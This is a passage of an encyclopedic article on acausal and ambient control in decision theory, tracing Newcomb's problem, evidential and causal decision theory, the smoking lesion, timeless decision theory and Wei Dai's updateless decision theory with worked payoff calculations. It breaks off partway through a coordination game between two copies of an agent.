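# Acausal control, ambient control and logical dependence in decision theory

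## What a choice controls in Newcomb's problem (1969–2005)

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. On the usual view, a choice matters because of what it causes, as when turning a key starts an engine. Acausal control is the influence of a decision on something it does not cause, such as yesterday's prediction of that decision, or the choice of an exact copy of the agent in a distant room. Defenders of the idea hold that these things depend logically on the decision. If a predictor followed the agent's own decision procedure, the prediction and the decision can differ only if the predictor or the agent made a mistake.

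The idea has two main forms. In explicit acausal control, the problem statement specifies where the agent's decision enters, for instance by stipulating that a predictor runs a copy of the agent. In ambient control, the agent has to work this out from a definition of itself and a separate definition of the world. Both forms grew out of a long debate among philosophers about Newcomb's problem.

### Two boxes and two formulas

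William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, invented the puzzle. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied her and put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this, and the predictor has left by the time she chooses.

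| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the puzzle in 1974 as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, and required only "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) specifies that the predictor has been right 99% of the time, so the expected payoffs can be calculated.

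Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility. They differ over which probabilities go into the calculation. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets the formulas side by side; in slightly simpler notation they are:

EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A, S)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P_A(S) × V(A, S)

Here A is an act, S is a state of the world (the box is full, or it is empty), V(A, S) is the value of doing A in that state, and the sum runs over the states. P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S, given the news that the agent does A. P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that she brings A about. Fusco illustrates the difference with a Rolex: learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, even though buying one makes you poorer. If the agent is certain that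 her act has no causal bearing on S, then P_A(S) equals P(S), the probability she gave S before she considered the act.

For EDT the sums come out as follows, with dollars standing in for utility:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. Nothing she does now can change what is in it, so p is the same in both rows:

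One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever p is. The two theories would disagree even if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss rather than 99% reliable, because EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers worked out that figure for themselves.

### Dominance, and why correlation looks too weak

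The case for two-boxing does not need any probabilities. Whether the money is in the box is already settled, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. An act that does better than its rival in every state *dominates* it, and under the dominance principle the agent should take the dominant act.

As stated, the dominance argument would also justify bad decisions. A student could reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in both cases she would rather have spent the week at the beach, and that she should therefore not study. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes. Dominance also depends on how the states are divided. If the states are "he predicted correctly" and "he predicted wrongly", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Dominance reasoning therefore needs a rule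 about when it applies. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner proposed using it only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem they are not, so the two-boxer's argument would not apply.

Nozick had formulated that rule himself in 1969 and then rejected it. He explained why in Gardner's column, using the example of a man who does not know whether S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should choose baseball because an academic choice would be evidence that S is his father. The choice changes what he should believe about his parentage, but not who his father is. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning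 fails only where the acts *influence* the states.

The smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980), is the better-known case of this kind. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion, and she values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. Since smoking is a symptom of the lesion, cancer is more likely given that she smokes than given that she refrains, and EDT recommends refraining once the difference in probability exceeds one in a thousand. She then gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news, even though refraining does not prevent the cancer. David Lewis, the Princeton philosopher who became one of CDT's main architects, called this kind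 of choice an irrational policy of "managing the news".

Evidential theorists respond with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by giving the agent a craving, she can feel the craving before she acts. She then already has her evidence about the lesion, and lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it. Similarly, in Nozick's case, the man should learn as much about his genes from *preferring* the academic life as from choosing it. But as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the version of EDT that recommends smoking also recommends two-boxing. It therefore gives up one-boxing, the verdict that made EDT attractive.

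### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Causal decision theorists also face an awkward result, since they leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with $1,000,000. Nozick observed that the two-boxer fully expects to find the opaque box empty and takes both boxes anyway. Of the first 148 letters about the puzzle, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both.

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) answers the taunt in its title by arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It was already missing when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis quotes the moral that Allan Gibbard and William Harper had drawn, that a good enough predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that their wealth is no evidence about what is rational. Stalnaker (1980) made a related point about regret. If you took both boxes,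 you should bet that the million is not there, whereas if you had taken one, you should have bet that it was. But acting differently would have changed the fair odds without changing whether the million was there.

This reply depends on what "would have" means. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), one of the first published statements of CDT, bases rational choice on propositions of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". The two-boxer reasons that "if I had taken only one box, I would have been $1,000 poorer". The one-boxer uses a different sort of conditional, "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and both conditionals can be true of the same person at the same time.

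Lewis had hoped to show that even one-boxers must accept the moral about rewarded irrationality, but he found that he couldn't. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on he will put a million in the opaque box exactly when he foresees the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing goes with the million, so EDT recommends it and it is not irrational after all. The same argument applies to two-boxing. If the two are tied, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million, but then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and there is no tie. The announcement therefore contradicts itself. So a predictor can openly reward what CDT counts as irrational, but not what EDT does. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which the evidential theorist can consistently treat the millions as a sign of who is right and the causal theorist can consistently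 dismiss them.

A two-boxer can protest that the game is rigged. One could invent a predictor who enriches only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't persuade anyone to make decisions alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet game rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for what they decide. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reason. This seems to describe the game correctly, though a committed two-boxer will say that the offer came too late for her to affect the prediction.

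There is also some reason to think that the predictor and the lesion differ in kind. A causal decision theorist would readily bind herself to one-box if the commitment took effect before the predictor made up his mind. She would not bind herself to give up smoking, even if the commitment took effect before the cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health. By her own standards, then, the background facts depend on her dispositions in the first case but not in the second.

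### Copies, and why causation looks too strong

The difference is easier to see in a prisoner's dilemma between twins. An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each twin therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. CDT recommends defecting because nothing one twin does affects the other. Both twins reason this way, so each leaves with $1,000.

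Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He redescribes defecting as taking a visible $1,000, and cooperating as leaving it, in which case the other prisoner receives $1 million. Each prisoner can then take the thousand or leave it, and may also get the million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it. He gets it if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand. Newcomb's problem keeps the first two conditions and changes the third, so that the player gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave his thousand.

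Lewis then loosens what counts as a prediction. It need not come before my choice, as long as my choice doesn't cause it. It need not be anyone's belief either. A machine could release the money when some process gives the right result, so long as that process is *potentially* predictive of my choice. The best predictive process is simulation, which means putting a replica of me in a replica of my situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be made of flesh and blood, bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica of me is another person in the same situation, namely you. You may be a poor replica, but the threshold for how reliably you match my choice is only 0.5005, averaged over the cases where I take the thousand and where I leave it.

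Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, and he took the thousand in both (which in the dilemma means defecting), "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". This is hard to accept when the partners are perfect copies. If the twins are deterministic and face exactly the same situation, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is far better for each of them. The dominance argument relies on comparing each of these outcomes with one in which the twins choose differently, which cannot happen.

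Still, the impossibility of a mismatch cannot be the full explanation. Suppose a lesion *always* caused both smoking and cancer. There would be no healthy smokers, but giving up cigarettes to protect one's lungs would be as silly as before. If the twins' case is different, it must be because of how their choices are connected.

John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, made an early attempt to name the connection. He imagines a deterministic, perfectly symmetrical universe in which a mirror-image double does whatever he does. When he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills a second bird with a second stone. He admits that he doesn't throw the second stone or cause his double to throw it, but he can make certain that the double throws by throwing his own. He calls this "quasi-causing", and holds that it is as good as causing if you want a dead bird. Each double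 quasi-causes what the other does, and quasi-causing can also run backwards in time. If Newcomb's predictor uses a computer model that runs faster than the person it models, then the person's choice now quasi-causes the choice the model has already made, and the model's choice causes, in the ordinary way, the box to be full or empty. Quasi-causing also comes in degrees, and Leslie would still cooperate with a model that matched him 92% of the time.

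A causal decision theorist can answer that "If I were to throw, he would throw" looks like what Lewis calls a back-tracking counterfactual, which reasons from a supposed act back to whatever must have come before it and then forward to something else. Lewis refused to let these guide choice, and the lesion case shows why, since "if I were to smoke, I would have the lesion" is built the same way. Leslie has to reply that quasi-causation is "a matter of replicas", and that a double who deliberates as I do is a replica of my deciding, while a lesion isn't. This separates the cases correctly, but it depends heavily on the notion of a replica, and Leslie says little about what makes one thing a replica of another.

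### Programs, proofs and an awkward "if"

The notion is more precise for computer programs than for people. A *deterministic program* always goes through the same steps and produces the same output when given the same input. Two machines that run it correctly on the same input will produce the same output without any signal passing between them, even if one of them ran it last week, just as two working calculators give the same answer for 6288 + 1048. The program's output for that input is a mathematical fact, like the value of the sum.

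Logicians have exact tools for facts of this kind. A *formal theory* consists of a precise language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which concerns the whole numbers and can also describe what programs do. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check it. If a program stops and gives an output, Peano arithmetic can prove which output it gives. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Consistency matters because, in standard logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so its proofs are no evidence that a statement is true.

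The "if–then" of these theories is the material conditional, which is weaker than the everyday one. It is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false, so it is true whenever the first part is false. If an agent will in fact take one box, then "if I take both boxes, I get $1,000" and "if I take both boxes, I get a billion dollars" are both true of her. An agent who weighs her options has to consider acts she will not perform, and the material conditional gives her no guidance about those acts.

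In Gardner's column, Nozick reports a variant proposed by Newcomb himself. The predictor leaves a slip of paper with an integer written on it, and the agent gets the million only if the integer is prime. Her choice cannot make a number prime, but Nozick replied, on behalf of those who believe in backward causation, that it need only affect which number the predictor wrote down. That reply does not help an agent who is herself a deterministic program. What she will choose is already a mathematical fact about her code, as fixed as the primality of 7, and a predictor who runs the code learns that same fact. If her choice controls the prediction, it does so through something that could not have been otherwise. Correlation is too weak to count as control, because she would then have to give up smoking on account of the lesion. Requiring causation seems too strong, because she should then defect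 against her own copy. The remaining question is whether some relation stronger than correlation but weaker than causation ties the prediction and the copy to her decision without also tying the lesion to it.

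## Explicit acausal control, with the agent written into the problem (2006–2009)

The computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, looked for such a relation in how a machine makes choices. On his account, choosing is a computation in which the machine works out what would be true if it took each available action, then takes the action with the best result. To do this, it needs means–end links of the form "if I did this, that would be so". Drescher claims that some of these links are acausal, and that an agent should act on them for the same reason it acts on the familiar causal ones.

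Drescher restated the argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, with a deliberately trivial example. Assume the universe is deterministic, and say that its total state at a given moment has property P if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. Suppose that, on a whim, he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P. He only has to raise his hand. The old state had P if he raises it and lacked P if he keeps it down, although his action doesn't change the past or send anything back in time. Drescher concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. If he wanted P but kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would be making the fatalist's mistake of doing nothing because everything is already determined.

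The payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on a property of this kind, since the box is full if the earlier state of the world was one that leads to one-boxing. Drescher also considers a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing a million in the large box, and puts the million there only if the simulated agent leaves the thousand. Drescher holds that an agent who sees the million should still leave the thousand, because if she were to take both boxes, the million would not be there, even though she can see it. He concedes that this is "shockingly counter-intuitive".

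Drescher's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma involves no predictor. Both players are competent enough to find the correct answer, and both know this. Someone who can add knows what another competent person will get for a sum, because she can do the same sum herself. Similarly, if cooperating is the correct answer for one player, it is correct for the other, so each can cooperate as a means to the other's cooperation. He thinks the argument extends to cases where the person I help is not the person who helps me, which brings it close to the Golden Rule. But the argument assumes perfectly rational players, and he knew of no satisfactory treatment of imperfectly rational ones.

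The raised-hand example does not show which "would be if" links should guide choice, because in a deterministic universe every act is tied this tightly to the past. That includes acts that are mere symptoms, such as smoking in the version of the lesion case where the correlation is perfect. Drescher needed an account of this, and he said that the talk did not contain one. He described the book's proposal as a sketch of a "modified evidentialist theory" and pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's work as a possible source of something more rigorous.

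### The calculators on Mars and Venus

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had outlined his *timeless decision theory* (TDT) that August in a blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Its one-sentence version begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent should also choose as though it controls the output of every other copy or simulation of that computation.

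TDT builds on the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a graph, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. An equation gives each node's value from its *parents* (the nodes with arrows into it) plus random noise that is independent of the noise at every other node. Common causes therefore "screen off" their effects from each other. If neither of two variables affects the other, and you know all their common causes and nothing about their joint effects, then learning one variable should tell you nothing more about the other.

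Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), illustrates this with two envelopes. Someone on Earth writes a letter, copies it, and sends one copy to Mars and one to Venus. If you have not read the letter, you can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars envelope, because the contents of both have a common cause. If you have already read the letter, opening one envelope gives you no new information about the other.

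Now replace the envelopes with two calculators, and go through the same steps.

1. A factory on Earth makes both machines and sets them to compute 123 × 456. You inspect them as closely as you like before launch, down to their exact physical state. You have not done the multiplication yourself.
2. One machine goes to Mars and the other to Venus. Neither affects the other, and you know every physical cause that they share.
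3. By the screening-off rule, whatever uncertainty you still have about the two displays should be independent.
4. You hear that the display on Mars shows 56,088. You immediately conclude that the one on Venus shows 56,088 too, before any light could have travelled between them.

Steps 3 and 4 conflict, so the graph must be missing a common cause. You have observed all the physical causes, so Yudkowsky concludes that the missing node stands for the result of 123 × 456, which you do not yet know, and that it has an arrow to each display. He points out that we already reason as though such a node existed. If two of three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, we take the displays as evidence about the true product, and then conclude that the third calculator made an error.

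This is a good argument about the beliefs of a reasoner who has not done the multiplication. Someone who did it before launch would be certain of both displays, and there would be no correlation left to explain. The extra node therefore represents a gap in someone's knowledge of mathematics, and it seems odd to say that anyone could control such a gap. The agent's own case is special because, even if she knows her code completely, she cannot know what it will output until she has finished deciding.

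### Setting the output

To turn the graph into a decision theory, Yudkowsky uses Pearl's operation of *intervention*, also known as surgery. To intervene on a node, you delete the equation that normally determines it, cut the arrows from its parents, and set it to the value you want to consider. You then recompute everything downstream using the other equations, which are unchanged. Ordinary conditioning also changes what you believe about the node's causes, whereas intervention does not.

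In *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon (2009) gives the example of a beach where attendance depends on the day of the week and on whether it is sunny, and sunshine depends on the season. To work out whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, you keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, ignore the season, and compute the attendance. If you had instead *learned* that Wednesday was sunny, you would also have become more confident that it was summer.

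CDT, in these terms, intervenes on the physical act. TDT intervenes on C, the output of the agent's decision computation. With K for everything else that the agent knows, including the initial state of her own computation, the theory tells her to choose the action A that maximises

TDT: EU(A) = Σ P(O | do(C = A), K) × V(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, V(O) is the value of an outcome, and do(C = A) means that she intervenes to set C to A.

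The formula is self-referential because C is the output of the computation that evaluates it. Drescher had shown how an agent that reasons about its own output can go wrong. Suppose action 6 is worth 6 and action 7 is worth 7. The agent works out the value of action 7, then considers action 6 and reasons, "I always choose the best action. So if I choose action 6, it must be worth at least 7." The inference is valid, but it contradicts the fact that action 6 is worth 6. Intervening on C blocks this inference because it cuts C off from whatever produces it, so supposing a different output implies nothing about the values that led to that output. The agent also need not simulate itself deciding in order to decide, which would start an endless regress.

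For Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, the equations are short:

- Act = C
- Prediction = C with probability 0.99, and the other option with probability 0.01
- Box = full if Prediction is "one box", otherwise empty

The box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent sets C to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "both boxes". The expected payoffs are therefore the same as EDT's, and TDT recommends one-boxing. But TDT calculates these figures by tracing arrows out of C, which leads it to disagree with EDT in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion gives the agent a taste for cigarettes, and she knows about the taste before she decides, so it belongs in K. No arrow runs from C to the lesion, so setting C to "smoke" leaves the probability of cancer unchanged and adds the pleasure of smoking.

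This reply to the lesion case is close to the evidentialist's tickle defence, which has the drawback of also recommending two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. TDT avoids this drawback because an agent who knows her desires still does not know what the computation will output, and the prediction depends on that output. The reply works only if the agent can observe her own desires. Yudkowsky says that an agent who cannot observe her own utility function falls outside the theory as he formulated it.

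Yudkowsky also argues that an intervention on the physical act gives bad predictions. A causal decision theorist who is about to smoke calculates with the general population's rate of the lesion, though a smoker is more likely than average to have it. The error is harmless there, since she should smoke anyway, but in Newcomb's problem the same error costs her the million. A causal decision theorist need not accept this argument, because she uses the probabilities in her formula to compare acts and can make her forecasts separately. But if she computes the value of two-boxing as if the box might well be full, while expecting to find it empty, she needs to explain why that value should guide her choice.

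The remaining main example is Parfit's hitchhiker. An entirely selfish agent is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $100 once she is there. In the city she is already safe, so paying can't causally improve her situation. It also isn't evidence of anything she doesn't already know, so she would keep the money under both CDT and EDT. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. A TDT agent recomputes everything downstream of C, including things she has already observed, and concludes that if she were not to pay, the driver would have left her to die. She therefore pays, without needing a prior promise.

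Once someone has supplied the graph, the problem is well posed and the agent can calculate the answer. A single rule gives one-boxing, smoking and paying the driver. The method also provides the definition Leslie lacked, that a replica is anything whose behaviour comes from the same computation as one's own. Yudkowsky estimated that TDT, with the graph set up correctly, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature.

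### Who draws the arrows

The acausal control here is explicit because whoever writes the problem specifies what depends on the agent. In the equations for Newcomb's problem, the writer put C on the right-hand side of two lines. The agent controls the prediction because the graph has an arrow from C to the prediction. If the writer leaves out an arrow, the agent will treat the corresponding thing as beyond her control, however closely it really depends on her. Functional decision theory, the successor to TDT, also starts from a given graph.

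Yudkowsky considers the charge that he has simply postulated his favourite answer. He replies that the story of Newcomb's problem allows only one causal graph. The contents of the box correlate with the agent's choice, the predictor acted in the past, neither act causes the other, and even a full inspection of the agent's code does not screen off the correlation. As with the calculators, there must be an unobserved common ancestor, and the output of the agent's computation is the obvious candidate. He invites readers to suggest another graph that fits the same facts. He also concedes that no known algorithm can find such graphs in general, and that whoever writes a philosophical puzzle supplies its causal structure.

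Salamon's post shows how much depends on that structure. An agent can use Pearl's method to compute what would happen only after somebody has decided which node represents her options. Salamon describes three candidates for that node. In the second column of the table, the predictor scans the agent's brain. In the third, the opponent runs the agent's algorithm but cannot inspect her.

| Node that the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
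|---|---|---|
| Her physical action | Take both boxes | Defect |
| The physical workings that produce her action | Take one box | Defect |
| The output of the algorithm she runs | Take one box | Cooperate |

An agent who sets her physical workings takes one box for an ordinary causal reason, because her brain state affected the scan. Only the agent who sets the algorithm's output controls things that no physical process connects to her. Salamon explained to a reader that whichever node an agent sets, she must treat it as uncorrelated with everything except its effects. So even before they calculate anything, the three agents disagree about what depends on them.

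A commenter on the post added a case in which the correlation looks just as strong but the arrow is missing. The predictor looks only at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead. Everyone with a red dot has a mental dysfunction that makes them answer "one box" to any question, and everyone with a blue dot has a working brain and has always taken both boxes. The predictor's record is excellent, but an agent with a blue dot would gain nothing by taking one box, because the dot does not depend on what her computation outputs. Determining which graph is right therefore requires knowing how the predictor works, not just how often it has been right.

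Most of the gaps in TDT that Yudkowsky lists in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* involve computations that depend on other computations, have an uncertain correlation with them, or reason about them in the abstract without simulating them exactly. TDT had no general rule for drawing the graph in any of these cases. They are ordinary cases, since two people who think alike rarely run identical code, and a good judge of character does not simulate anyone neuron by neuron.

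Another gap concerned agents that respond to each other's way of deciding. In a counterexample posted under *Ingredients*, the reader has to submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs running TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. The TDT programs know what the reader has submitted, but each has an even chance of facing that program or another TDT program. If the reader submits a CDT program, a TDT program that cooperates gets 5 half the time, an average of 2.5, whereas one that defects gets only 1, because the other TDT program would defect too. The TDT program therefore cooperates, and a CDT program facing it defects and gets 6, where a TDT program in its place would have got 5.

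Yudkowsky answered that he had designed TDT for problems where the predictor responds to *what* the agent decides, while these opponents respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. He added that the TDT programs might instead defect against anyone who submits a CDT program, to discourage the trick. He said it was an open problem which side gets to set its policy first. His reply seems a fair defence of the original claim, but it leaves TDT without a solution for many encounters between agents who can read each other's code.

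### When one computation depends on another

Drescher had praised TDT as the most promising decision theory he knew of. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), he showed that a natural definition of dependence between computations goes wrong in a variant of the transparent boxes. Under this definition, computation B depends on computation A if supposing an output for A lets us infer something about the output of B.

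The predictor puts a million in the large box if exactly one of two statements is true: that the agent would take one box on seeing the million, and that some extremely remote digit of pi is zero. On seeing the million, the agent can reason that if she takes one box, the digit is not zero, and if she takes both, it is. By the inferential standard, the digit depends on her choice, and if she cared enough about its being zero, she would take both boxes to make it so. This is absurd, because her choice cannot affect the digits of pi. Yudkowsky suggested that the agent should not hold fixed any mathematical knowledge she had gained by observing an effect of her own decision. She learned that exactly one of the statements is true by seeing the million, so she could no longer use that knowledge to link her choice to pi. He hoped this patch was a special case of a more elegant rule, but he did not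 have that rule.

In the discussion that followed, readers tried writing the problem as a short program instead of a graph. Let S be the agent's decision procedure. The program calls S once to make the prediction and once to produce the act, and we ask which output of S leads to the largest payoff. Drescher objected that using the same symbol in both places already assumes the dependence. One could equally write the program the way a causal decision theorist sees the problem, with S1 for the procedure the predictor runs and S for the agent's own. S1 and S in fact give the same answer, but if S gave a different one, S1's answer would stay the same, so the agent should take both boxes.

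One reader replied that the program is part of the problem statement, and that the version with S1 describes a predictor who simulates somebody else. Drescher pointed out that the two versions describe the same physical events and give the same payoff for whatever the agent actually does. They differ only in what would have happened if she had acted differently, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about.

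Drescher agreed that the version with a single S was the right one, and wanted to know why. Two computations can run on different hardware, use different methods, and disagree on inputs that never come up, yet still match on the case at hand. Someone has to decide whether they count as one computation. If a thought experiment stipulates an exact copy, its author has already made that decision for the agent. Drescher was asking for a theory that would work out what follows from each choice using only the physical structure of the situation.

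## Updateless decision theory and the search for dependence (2009–2010)

Wei Dai had already proposed a theory in which the agent herself has to find out what depends on her choice. He contributed to LessWrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky outlined TDT, and wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. Readers came to call Dai's proposal *updateless decision theory*, or UDT.

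Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The agent has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which records all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y, as its decision. The agent asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than some other string Z, because simply running S would not help it work out what S ought to be.

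If a program P calls S as a subroutine with input X, then P receives Y instead of Z, and the agent can trace the difference through the rest of P's run. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y. The *logical consequences* are a wider class. If a program P′ never calls S, but calls a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S for the same input, then the choice of Y also determines what P′ receives. The link can also be partial, since S′ might return only the first bit of S's output or agree with S on only some inputs.

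Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program that is, so he gives her a list ⟨P1, P2, …⟩ of all the programs she cares about. An *execution history* Ei is a record of one way that Pi might run, and a utility function U assigns a value to each list of histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. The algorithm is as follows.

1. Receive the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, look inside the programs and form a probability distribution P_Y, which says how likely each list of histories is if S returns Y on input X.
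3. Calculate the expected utility of each output, where the sum runs over all the lists of histories: EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)
4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

The world's dependence on the agent enters at step 2. P_Y comes from a subroutine that Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", known in later discussions as the mathematical intuition module. The agent needs it because she cannot deduce everything that follows from a program's code and must form beliefs about what probably follows. Dai does not say how the module works. He lists handling mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, and regards even the use of expected utility here as a placeholder.

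If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, she can represent them with a fixed weight for each program and a separate utility function for its histories. The weights work like prior probabilities of possible worlds, but she never revises them. She uses the input X to identify which output she is now choosing, but not to rule out any programs. *Updatelessness* means choosing in this way, without discarding the possibilities that one's observations seem to rule out.

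An updateless agent can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and the program scores her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appeared. Before the first draw, her best probability for red is 5/10. If the first ball is red, her best probability for red on the next draw is 4/9, the same as for an agent who updates. The runs in which the first ball was white call S with a different history as input, so her answer after a red ball doesn't affect them. Her choices differ from an updating agent's only when a possibility she seems to have ruled out still depends on what she does now.

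### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, devised such a problem. Omega, the forum's usual name for an extremely good predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. In the problem, the coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for the money.

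Dai turns the story into a short program:

- The agent starts with a balance of $100.
- If the coin is heads, the program runs S on the input "heads", and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100".
- If the coin is tails, the program runs a function called Omega_Predict, which tries to work out what S would return on the input "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", the program adds $10,000.

An agent who updates on seeing heads compares a final balance of $0 with one of $100, and refuses. TDT also recommends refusing, because the result of the toss is not downstream of her computation's output. Dai's agent keeps both runs of the program in view, each with a weight of one half. With a perfect predictor, and with dollars standing in for utility, she calculates:

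Pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050

Refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

These figures assume that the prediction matches the choice. In general, let a be the probability the module assigns to Omega predicting payment if S("heads") is "give $100", and let b be the corresponding probability if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01.

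| The module's conclusion about Omega_Predict | a | b | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It always matches S | 1 | 0 | 5,050 | 100 |
| It matches S 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4,550 | 600 |
| Its output has nothing to do with S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,550 | 2,600 |

A very weak link is therefore enough, but the module has to detect it. If Omega_Predict simply calls S, the link is a computational consequence and easy to detect. If it contains a rewritten S′ that gives the same answers by another method, the module has to establish that S and S′ are equivalent. A module that failed to do this would set a equal to b. The agent would then refuse and average $100 instead of $5,050, even though Omega predicts her perfectly.

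Paying still looks odd to someone who has just watched the coin land heads. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, which AlephNeil, a newcomer to the forum, posted in May 2010, defends paying. It assumes that every outcome of a random event really occurs, in parallel universes, and that there is no difference in principle between me and a functionally identical automaton. On these assumptions, Omega's simulation of me is just another place where I act. The problem then reduces to whether I should press a button that loses me $100 if the coin was heads and wins me $10,000 if it was tails, and of course I should.

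Someone who rejects those premises can answer that the person with the button does not know how the coin landed, whereas the person facing Omega does. They can still accept the more modest argument that anyone who could fix their response before the toss would choose to pay. This is a good reason to build an agent that pays, but less clearly a reason for someone to pay if they never made that commitment and already know the coin landed heads.

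### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai published a correction to his theory. He had assumed that an agent who picked the best output for each input would end up with the best overall pattern of behaviour, but he found a simple game in which this fails.

Omega copies the agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees only her own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The copy with number 1 has to work out what S("1") = A implies about S("2"). If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses A, and both options are worth $10. If she breaks this tie by taking A, the other copy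 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

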